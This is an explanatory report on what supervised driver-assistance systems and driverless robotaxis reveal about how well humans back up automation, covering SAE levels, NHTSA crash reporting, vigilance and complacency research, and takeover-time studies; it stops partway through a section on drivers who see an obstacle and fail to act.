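# Supervised Driver Assistance and Driverless Cars as Evidence on Human Backup

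## Who is the backup in a supervised car, and who is it in a driverless one?

Driving automation uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake a road vehicle. It reaches the public in two main forms. In supervised driver assistance, the car works the controls while a person in the driver's seat watches the road, steps in when something goes wrong and stays responsible for the driving. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise are examples. In driverless operation, nobody in the car can take over. Alphabet's Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, and Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run others.

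Supervised and driverless cars both make mistakes. A human backup is a person whose job is to notice a machine's failure and correct it before it does harm. In a supervised car the backup is an ordinary motorist, while a driverless car has no backup on board. Millions of supervised cars and several thousand driverless ones are on the road, and they now provide one of the largest bodies of evidence on how well people back up a machine that is usually right. People have a similar role when an AI agent must wait for their approval before it acts.

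### Who notices and who acts

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. The levels describe how the person and the car divide the work of driving, not how skilled the car is. The division that matters for backup is who notices a failure and who acts on it. A car that crosses a whole city without its owner touching the wheel is still Level 2 if the owner has to watch.

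The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, uses the same scale, with short definitions in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both at once, and the human must remain "fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". So at Level 2 the driver must both notice problems and act on them. That duty covers failures of the automation as well as hazards on the road, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. The car may sound an alarm, but the driver can't count on one. If an error comes with no warning, which is called a silent failure, the driver has to find it alone.

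In a Level 3 car, the system drives under set conditions and the person may look away, but must take back control when prompted. The system is therefore responsible for detecting that it needs help, and the person for taking over. Mercedes-Benz has sold one such system, Drive Pilot, for motorway traffic. The arrangement depends on the system detecting early enough that it is nearing its limits, and on the person, who may have been reading a moment earlier, taking over in time.

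A Level 4 car does all the driving within set limits and acts as its own backup, bringing itself to a safe stop if something fails. The people inside are passengers. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel, and in July 2026 it received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). A Level 5 car would do the same on every road in all conditions.

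A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers intend it for, including roads, speeds, weather and places. A company can widen this domain without changing the system's level of automation. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

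Some human backups are employees rather than ordinary motorists. A trained test operator sits in a self-driving car under development and takes over when it makes a mistake. NHTSA classes such a prototype as an "automated driving system", its term for Levels 3 to 5, because the definition depends on what the finished product is meant to do, regardless of who is in the seat during testing. Once the operator has left the car, remote assistance staff can still respond to its requests for help or suggest a path, usually without steering it. If they act only on request, they are little help with a failure the software has not detected.

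Supervised cars also have a driver monitoring system, which checks whether the driver is paying attention, either by measuring the torque of their hands on the steering wheel or by using a camera on their face. BlueCruise and Super Cruise use a camera, so they can let drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways.

### How large the fleets are

The supervised fleet is much larger than the driverless one. Tesla counted 1.48 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in its filing for the second quarter of 2026. In *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, an account of Tesla's results for the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology, 苏 (2026) reports 1.74 million by the third quarter, up 67% from a year earlier. More than three quarters of Tesla's new cars in North America now come with a subscription, and the system has over 100,000 users in the European Union. Tesla is also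 one of many makers. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about its crash-reporting rules, NHTSA estimates that about 43 companies a year will have Level 2 crashes to report.

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) gives a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. In September, Waymo's cars completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day, according to the state data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Tesla's robotaxis are at an earlier stage. 苏 reports that they had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver by the end of September, after roughly eightfold growth in one quarter. The Cybercab, which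 Tesla built as a robotaxi, joined the service in Austin on September 3.

### What a backup has to do

To step in, a person must be paying attention to the road, notice that something is wrong, understand what it is and that the machine isn't dealing with it, decide to intervene rather than wait, and use the right control with enough force. All of this has to happen before the crash becomes unavoidable.

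The NTSB investigated a crash in which a distracted driver failed to act as the backup. On a February night in 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in BlueCruise's hands-free mode was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The Chevrolet ahead of the Ford swerved right and missed the Honda, but the Ford hit it, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver was busy with the infotainment system, and the Ford recorded no braking or steering before the impact, by the driver or by the car. Investigators found that the Ford's driver had relied too heavily on the automation and that the Honda's driver was impaired by alcohol, which may have contributed. Ford's camera was meant to detect this sort of distraction, but a brief glance at the road was enough to reset its alert timer.

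The cars could still have collided if the Ford's driver had been looking ahead. A stationary car at night can look like a moving one, so the driver might have seen the Honda but mistaken it for slow traffic, which would have been a failure of understanding. A driver who saw that the Honda was stopped might have trusted the Ford to brake. That would have been a failure of decision, and a risky one, because the NTSB judged that the Ford's collision-avoidance systems probably couldn't handle a stationary car at night and at highway speed. A driver who correctly decided to brake might still have pressed the pedal a second too late.

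At 74.7 mph a car covers 33 metres a second and needs about 80 metres to stop under hard braking (at, say, 7 metres per second squared). If the obstacle comes into view 130 metres ahead, the driver has a second and a half to react before hard braking must begin. Swerving can take less room if the next lane is free.

The chances of getting each step right also multiply. If a hypothetical driver gets each of the five steps right 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones went right, the whole chain works 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77%. This driver's miss rate, the share of dangerous machine failures that the backup fails to correct in time, is therefore about 23%, even though the driver is good at every step.

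### The Standing General Order

Much of the public crash data on both kinds of car comes from reports required by NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency issued in June 2021 and has since amended three times. The latest amendment took effect on June 16, 2025. The order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named, so private motorists don't have to report. As of May 2026 there were 106 of these companies, including carmakers, equipment suppliers and robotaxi operators. A company has to report a crash once it has "notice" of it, which can come from a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified the facts.

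Every reported crash happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States, with the system engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. The other reporting thresholds depend on the level of automation.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
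| A tow-away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, where the automated car was the sole vehicle or struck something | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

NHTSA's 30-second window is important for studying human backup because, without it, a driver who took the wheel three seconds before impact would be recorded as an ordinary motorist who crashed. NHTSA says the window allows for the time a handoff takes and for "mode confusion", when a driver is mistaken about whether the person or the machine is in control. Even a failed attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement. Tesla uses a five-second window in its own safety statistics, which Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticized in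 a June 2026 letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). A crash ten seconds after the driver took over would fall inside NHTSA's window but outside Tesla's.

The 2025 amendment eased the reporting burden on companies. It extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, ended monthly filings for companies with nothing to report, and let one company report a crash on behalf of several. Companies also no longer have to report many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car. The law firm Sidley concluded in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the order's basic structure had survived. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was, rejected a request to drop Level 2 systems from it, and said it was planning a rulemaking to turn it into a regulation. The reporting duty currently runs for three years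 from April 2025.

Companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drove. NHTSA refused to add this requirement, saying that the order is meant to give early warning of defects and was never meant to produce scorecards. The two senators want companies to report mileage and fleet sizes. They also object that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts crash details as confidential business information. The order allows companies to claim confidentiality for the software version, the written narrative, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain.

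NHTSA expects about 3,704 crash reports a year for Level 2 systems and 5,425 for automated driving systems. These totals don't allow a fair comparison of safety, although driverless cars would look far worse if the totals were divided by the millions of supervised cars and the few thousand robotaxis. The comparison is unfair because a crash that only dents a bumper can count for one type of system and not the other, and because the automated driving total includes test cars with an operator aboard. NHTSA also acknowledges that companies had sometimes reported one type of system as the other.

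### What a fair comparison would need

It is still tempting to compare the two kinds of car, because both do the same physical driving on public roads and only the supervised car has a person ready to step in. Together they look like an experiment on how much that person helps.

A supervised car's crash rate is the product of the machine's error rate and the driver's miss rate. Suppose the car makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its driver misses one error in a hundred. It would then crash once per million miles. A driverless car with no one to catch its errors would have to go a million miles between them to do as well. The two cars would have equal crash rates, and we couldn't tell from those rates alone which car had an excellent machine and which relied on an excellent driver.

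In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions that data from deployed systems must meet to support a ranking. For cars, this means counting crashes of the same severity, over known mileage, in similar places and conditions, with similar chances that a crash gets recorded, and against a suitable comparator. The usual comparator is a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of ordinary drivers adjusted for the places and roads where a robotaxi fleet drives. Even mileage needs care because, by Hubbard's account, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so often nobody is in the car to be injured.

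All of that would show which kind of car is safer. To show what the human contributes, a study would also have to compare the same machine and software on the same roads, with and without a person able to take over. Without such a comparison, researchers have to measure the miss rate directly, by watching what people do when the automation they are supervising goes wrong.

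## Why do people stop noticing the failures of a machine that is usually right?

People had trouble noticing rare signals on a dull display long before cars could steer themselves. During the Second World War, British aircrews over the Bay of Biscay searched for German submarines by watching a radar screen for a small blip. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

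Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in equal steps and report the occasional jump of two steps at once. Over a two-hour session, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15. When a task is very demanding, the decrement can appear within the first few minutes.

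The drop in detection varies a good deal. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares results from three laboratories that gave people about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from roughly 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is awkward for supervised driving, since carmakers rely partly on telling drivers to pay attention. A lack of conscientiousness probably isn't the cause, because rats and jumping spiders show a similar decline, and caffeine helps both.

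### Boredom, exhaustion or expectation

Psychologists have three main explanations for the decrement, and they imply different remedies.

Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, describe two explanations for why attention declines during monitoring. The underload account holds that watching is so monotonous that the watcher's arousal drops and their mind wanders to something more interesting. If so, attention should decline more steeply during duller tasks, and some extra stimulation should help. The depletion account holds that paying attention when almost nothing happens is hard work and uses up limited mental resources. If so, watchers should report effort and stress, tire sooner on more demanding tasks, and need rest more than entertainment.

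According to the expectation account, watchers begin by overestimating how often signals occur. As they learn the true rate, they want more evidence before they report one. If so, false alarms should fall along with correct detections, and the decline should be worst when signals are rarest. Someone who knew the true rate from the start should show little decline.

Researchers can use signal detection theory to test why people stop noticing failures. The theory distinguishes a watcher's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell a signal from a non-signal, from the watcher's criterion, which is how much evidence the watcher wants before reporting a signal. A loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion both produce more misses, but only the stricter criterion also produces fewer false alarms.

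Experiments have repeatedly found a stricter criterion. In 1977 John Swets, one of the theory's developers, surveyed them and found that this change often accounted for the whole decline. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. A later analysis of 138 experimental conditions found some loss of sensitivity in most of them. But many of the tasks were so easy that people gave almost no false alarms from the start. False alarms can't fall below zero, so a watcher who has only become stricter can appear to have lost sensitivity.

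People watching a machine may also stop paying attention for short periods, and more recent work gives these lapses a larger role. When researchers reanalysed one large data set in 2022 with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence of lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity.

None of the three accounts explains all the evidence. Showing people a faster stream of events makes them miss more signals, even when the chance that any one event is a signal stays the same. That is hard to explain by expectation alone and fits depletion better. But Chong and Baldwin point out that nobody has defined the "resources" that are supposed to run out, and that the brain's energy use barely changes when a person concentrates. Research on driving gives the underload account some support. Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024), in *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic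 information and driver attention*, found that drivers stayed more vigilant when the car read road-sign messages aloud. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that several causes operate at once, in proportions that depend on the task. That seems right, though it makes performance on a new task hard to predict.

### Why rarer failures are harder to catch

If the expectation account is right, even a tireless and perfectly rational watcher would miss a larger share of a machine's failures as they become rarer.

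Suppose that a driver keeps meeting moments when the car seems slow to react. Usually the car is about to brake, but in a fraction p of these moments it has failed. The driver has to decide from ambiguous evidence, and both mistakes have a cost. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the driver should intervene only when the evidence favours a failure by a ratio of more than

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless intervention / cost of a missed failure).

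If the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both cases, the driver catches a share Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′) of the failures. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and d′, the sensitivity, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations.

A driver with a d′ of 2 who considers a missed failure a hundred times worse than needless braking would catch 84% of failures if one hesitation in 100 were a real failure. That share would fall to 44% at one in 1,000 and 10% at one in 10,000. Making the machine a hundred times more reliable still makes it safer overall, but it cuts the number of uncaught failures only about 17-fold, because the driver catches a smaller share of them.

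These numbers are hypothetical, and they apply only to failures that are hard to recognise. A driver who is looking should notice a concrete barrier in plain view, however rarely the car fails to avoid one. But experiments do support the general pattern. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people detect a larger share of signals when signals are frequent. People who have trained with frequent signals also keep detecting more of them later, even if signals become less frequent.

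Drivers of partly automated cars can already go far longer without having to intervene than watchers in the classic experiments went between signals. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) cites an analysis of one such car that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two to four hours at 65 mph. The three laboratories gave their watchers a signal about every two minutes, so their detection rates may overstate how well supervising drivers notice failures.

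### Complacency and Bainbridge's ironies

Drivers may also check a machine less because it has usually been right, which is called automation complacency. Unlike the vigilance decrement, which builds up over minutes and can be reversed by rest, complacency builds up over the machine's whole record. Even a well-rested driver can therefore be complacent in the first minute of a commute.

Watching a reliable machine less closely can be reasonable, because nearly every check finds nothing and the driver could use that attention for something else. But a long run of successes is weak evidence about how the machine will handle situations it has not yet encountered.

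*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in process plants and on flight decks. Engineers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they couldn't automate, including noticing when the automation has gone wrong. Drawing on Mackworth's work, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. So the plant needs an automatic alarm. But the alarm can fail too, and the same operator is supposed to notice, but won't check it effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time.

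Some obvious fixes don't help much. A manager can make operators write down readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Artificial failures would keep operators busy, but Bainbridge thought adding them was a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system. Operators who rarely control the plant also lose the skill to do so, and they need it most in an emergency, when they have little time to regain control.

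Bainbridge also noticed that automation can hide its own failures. A controller that compensates for a growing fault keeps the readings steady until it can no longer compensate. A car that steadily corrects its steering against a deflating tyre could hide the fault from its driver in the same way. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Silent failures in cars are dangerous because they give the driver no obvious sign that something is wrong.

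### What happens during a single drive

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), 22 people sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards that the car might not handle. They reacted more slowly as the drive went on and detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning (Space Daily, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?*, 2018). They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, which fits the depletion account better than boredom does. But McWilliams and Ward cite other experiments in which drivers reported a lower workload with automation than without it.

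Greenlee and DeLucia also worked on a larger experiment with 60 licensed drivers (Rice University, 2019). The drivers only had to monitor the road and didn't need to touch the wheel or pedals. New Atlas reported that their accuracy dropped by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes.

Neither result shows that automation was to blame, because anyone might tire after 40 minutes on a dull road. A later experiment by Greenlee's group therefore compared supervising with driving by hand. According to *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025), both groups detected fewer hazards as time passed, but only the supervising drivers became worse at telling hazards from harmless vehicles. They also raised more false alarms. Drivers who had simply learned to expect few hazards would have raised fewer, so expectation can't be the main explanation here.

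Sleepiness may be one reason people stop noticing the failures. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules drove a car by hand and supervised one that drove itself. They felt sleepier, slipped into sleep more often and reacted more slowly when supervising. The researchers think that many people are already short of sleep and that the activity of driving normally masks it.

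Scanlon and colleagues' own experiment is less clear-cut. Twenty-eight people completed two one-hour simulated drives, one by hand and one as a supervisor, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Brain activity associated with fatigue was stronger during supervision and increased over time in both drives, and participants' eyes were closed for more of the time when they supervised. Yet neither driving mode nor elapsed time had a significant overall effect on how quickly people responded to hazards. The researchers suggest that the electrodes may have picked up a problem before it affected behaviour. Or perhaps people can be quite drowsy and still respond adequately to an obvious event.

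Drivers who neglect the road may still be paying attention to other things. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, had 27 people make two ten-minute simulated drives past billboards, then gave them a surprise memory test. The participants looked at more of the billboards and recognised more of them when the car had been driving. Attention to billboards doesn't help a driver notice that the car has missed a stopped lorry. The same paper describes an on-road study in which drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving by hand and 64% of the time with automation on.

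On-road measurements of this kind are scarce. McWilliams and Ward reviewed 20 papers on the vigilance of drivers who supervise automation, and only two reported studies on real roads. To isolate the effect of monitoring, they excluded studies that allowed drivers to do something else, such as use a phone. That makes the results easier to interpret but leaves out much of what people do in their own cars.

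### What happens over weeks of use

In *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) filmed what drivers chose to do at the wheel. They lent Volvo S90s to 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system with which drivers are supposed to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers coded the video from motorways and similar roads for any activity that occupied both a driver's eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming.

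Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the trial, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table gives the share of driving time that each group spent on such activities.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
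| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand in the first two weeks, but more distracted with it on in the next two. Group A also took both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of its Pilot Assist time in the second period, up from 0.5% in the first. Group C was distracted for about a third of its Pilot Assist time from the start.

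The vigilance decrement is a poor explanation for the change in groups A and B. The average trip included only 13 minutes on the roads the researchers studied, and nothing suggests that trips grew much longer in the second fortnight. Complacency fits better, because the drivers had watched the system work for two weeks by then.

Some of these figures come from very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes during the second fortnight, so its 24.7% represents roughly nine minutes of distraction across ten people. The increase came from eating, grooming and similar activities, which rose from 1.1% to 24% of group B's Pilot Assist time, while use of phones and car controls fell from 6.7% to 1.3%. In group A, the overall rise in distraction with Pilot Assist was not statistically significant, but the rise in hands-off driving was.

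It is also unclear why group C was so different. Its drivers had the latest software, which kept the steering assistance on with fewer interruptions, and they used automation much more. Their training had also emphasised the system's benefits, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limits. Any of these differences could have made the drivers relax sooner.

The researchers couldn't control what the Volvos did on the road, so they couldn't show that a good record made drivers relax. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, came closer by varying the car's record. Their 45 participants each made five 25-minute simulated commutes through a city, one to two days apart. The car was hands-free and warned them if they looked away for too long. For 22 participants it drove faultlessly. For the other 23 it reached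 its limits five times per drive, and each time it signalled this and prompted them to take over.

About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, the car failed without warning for every participant. It did not respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign and kept going towards a construction barricade just under six seconds beyond the sign. Of the 22 participants who had seen only faultless driving, 19 reacted only after passing the sign, and eight hit the barricade or came within 1.5 seconds of hitting it. Of the 23 who had experienced the car's limits, 15 reacted after the sign, and four hit the barricade or came that close. Two people crashed in the first group and one in the second.

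Both groups had spent the same time at the wheel, so the vigilance decrement can't easily explain the difference. The group that had experienced the car's limits also trusted it less and looked at the instrument display more. But the two groups came from separate studies several months apart, without random assignment. The drivers who had experienced the car's limits had also practised taking over about 25 times, which may explain some of their advantage.

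### Why some drivers seem to stay alert

Some studies have not found that drivers become less attentive. In an experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), drivers seemed to work harder with Level 2 automation than without it, and may have paid more attention to the road. In Nkusi and colleagues' studies, participants looked away from the road about 20% of the time in all five drives, with no significant increase.

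Novelty explains part of this, because people watch an unfamiliar machine closely, as groups A and B did in the Volvo trial. After about six weeks with the car, the AAA Foundation's drivers paid significantly less attention to driving on undemanding roads. A study that tests each person once, in an unfamiliar car, will therefore tend to find better supervision than an owner provides after a month. Short sessions have a similar effect, since a vigilance decrement may not develop much in ten minutes.

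Being observed could make people more careful too. In a study by Nkusi and colleagues, participants who had seen only faultless driving seemed to take longer and longer glances away from the road over the first four drives, then shorter ones in the fifth. The researchers suspect that people expected something unusual in the last session, but they did not test the pattern statistically. Observation can't restrain people very strongly, however, because the drivers in Volvo group C knew there were cameras in the car.

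Field studies could also make automation look worse than it is, because drivers choose when to switch it on. If they prefer to use it on quiet stretches of road, they may be eating or checking a phone partly because the road is quiet, and might have done the same when driving by hand.

The choice of measure also matters, because a driver can be slow to respond to a secondary task either when engrossed in the road or when half asleep. The AAA Foundation used a detection response task, in which a driver responds to a small signal, such as a light or a buzz, unrelated to the traffic. Poorer responses suggest that the driver has less attention to spare, which the Foundation took as a sign that more of it was going to the road. Scanlon and colleagues, however, cite slower responses to a secondary task as evidence that automation reduces vigilance.

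Tracking glances can miss inattention, because a driver can face forward and avoid camera warnings while thinking about something else. Nkusi and colleagues suggest that their car's gaze warnings prevented an increase in the total time drivers spent looking away, but 12 of their 45 participants still came dangerously close to the barricade or hit it.

The most direct measure is whether people catch a silent failure they did not expect. It is also the hardest to collect, because each participant can be surprised only once or twice before starting to watch for the next failure. Three of Nkusi and colleagues' 45 participants crashed, a miss rate of about 7%. With so few people, the true rate for similar drivers in that situation could plausibly be from 1% to 18%.

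## How quickly and how well can a driver take over?

In a takeover, control passes from the machine to the human. The takeover is requested if the car sounds an alarm, as Level 3 cars are meant to, and unrequested if the driver has to act without one, as in Nkusi and colleagues' experiment with the construction barricade.

Most research concerns takeovers that the car requests. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only 34 of those averages came from conditions without a request. A published "takeover time" is therefore usually the time people need to respond to an alarm, which is weak evidence of how long they need to notice a silent failure.

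### From the alarm to stable control

In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) timed the steps of a requested takeover on a Swedish test track. The 33 participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo that seemed to drive itself, but a person hidden in the back was driving it with a second steering wheel and pedals. Participants could use a phone or tablet or read a magazine. After 30 minutes, a tone sounded and a message behind the steering wheel announced that the autopilot was ending. To switch it off, participants had to hold down two buttons on the wheel for 0.6 seconds.

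Some drivers got the request 9 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle, and others got it 18 seconds before. The table gives the average time from the request to each step.

| Step | Request 9 seconds ahead | Request 18 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| A hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First look at the road | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation switched off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
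| Eyes on the road for good | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

Most drivers looked at the display before the road, probably because the message appeared there. The order of the other steps varied. Two drivers fumbled the buttons and had to try again. Another driver had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook, so she had to put everything away before she could drive.

How long a driver takes to understand the traffic is harder to measure, because a camera can only record where the driver looks. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports a study on public roads in which 30 drivers each received four requests to take over. They always switched off the automation within 10 seconds, but they looked at the road less than in ordinary driving for up to 15 seconds after the request. About 5% switched off the automation without having looked ahead,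 so a driver can be in control for a few seconds without knowing what is in front of the car.

Stable control comes last, and the evidence on it is mixed. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza describe an earlier simulator experiment in which drivers had 5 or 7 seconds to deal with a hazard. Compared with people who had been driving by hand, these drivers steered later, strayed out of their lane, or braked and swerved two to three times as hard. But in a test-track experiment in Pipkorn's thesis, 17 drivers steered through simulated roadworks about as well after automated driving as they did by hand.

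The timing of the alarm may explain much of the difference. In the simulator experiments, the alarm usually sounded just as the hazard appeared, so the seconds drivers spent finding the wheel left them less time to avoid a crash. On the test track, the alarm sounded 5 to 6 seconds before the roadworks came into view. Driving a real car, with real motion, may also have helped, and nobody has separated that effect from the effect of the earlier alarm.

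### Why an average takeover time can mislead

Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across Zhang and colleagues' studies, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers tend to take longer when they have more time. When the same experiment tested both a short and a long deadline, the long one added an average of 1.35 seconds.

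*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found the same pattern in earlier studies. Drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to take over when they had 3 seconds to do so, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. In the paper's own simulator experiment, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. Someone who takes 20 seconds on an empty motorway may be adjusting the seat and checking the mirrors, and might be much quicker in an emergency. Unhurried times are therefore a poor measure of how quickly drivers can take over, but they do show how long drivers take when the car doesn't convey any urgency.

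Takeover time also depends on what the driver was doing. In Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29. Listening tasks and mentally demanding ones made no clear difference to the average. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a later meta-analysis of 42 papers, also distinguishes tasks by their demands on the eyes, ears, hands and mind. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds faster when they could hear or feel the alarm than when it was purely visual, though few studies made that comparison.

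Drivers were also one second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Most of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the published times come from people who had just practised. An owner who gets their first urgent request after months of uneventful commuting would probably be slower.

Even an accurate average is a poor guide to safety, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The average is then 2.8 seconds, but a deadline of 5.7 seconds, about twice the average, would be too short for one driver in 20, and one in 100 would need more than 8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of takeover times usually grows with the average, so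 holding a phone probably delays the slowest drivers by more than the average of 1.33 seconds.

The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, since they have no takeover time. If nine drivers react in 2 seconds and the tenth hits the obstacle without touching the controls, the study could report an average of 2 seconds.

Several of the studies found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Takeover time alone therefore doesn't measure how well a driver takes over, since one who swerves into the next lane after one second records a shorter time than one who checks the mirror first.

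### How far the car travels in the meantime

At 70 mph a car travels 31.3 metres a second. Under the hard braking of 7 metres per second squared assumed earlier, it needs about 70 metres to stop.

| Time before braking begins | Distance covered by then | Total distance to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 63 m | 133 m |
| 5 seconds | 156 m | 226 m |
| 10 seconds | 313 m | 383 m |

In 2 seconds, the car travels almost as far as it needs for braking. A driver who needs 10 seconds would have to start responding to an obstacle nearly 400 metres away, and other traffic will often hide it until the car is much closer. An alarm that sounds only once an obstacle is in plain view therefore can't be relied on to give a distracted driver enough time.

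### Watching an obstacle and not acting

A driver who is watching the road can skip several of these steps, so a supervising driver should be quicker than one who has been reading. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers who are watching actually act, using three experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving.

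Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that drove itself almost perfectly around a test track, following another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front suddenly steered around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Participants had glimpsed the object from a bend more than 10 seconds earlier, before the car in front hid it. When it reappeared, they were about 60 metres, or three seconds, away.

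In the first experiment, 30 people received only brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked for the object by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a stretch. One stared at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the object appeared. Only one person steered before the car braked.

The other two experiments added safeguards, and the car didn't brake. Sixteen people read a two-page manual that explained the car's limits and their duty to intervene. Another 60 had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom some days beforehand. They learned that the car could not detect objects on the road and watched videos of what to do. All 76 got reminders if they looked away for too long, and half of the trained group also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

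The reminders got drivers to watch the road more. Between 10 and 15 seconds before reaching the object, their eyes were on the road 93% of the time, up from 76% in the first experiment. But 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object. With a sample of this size, the true rate for similar drivers in the same situation could plausibly be between 19% and 39%.

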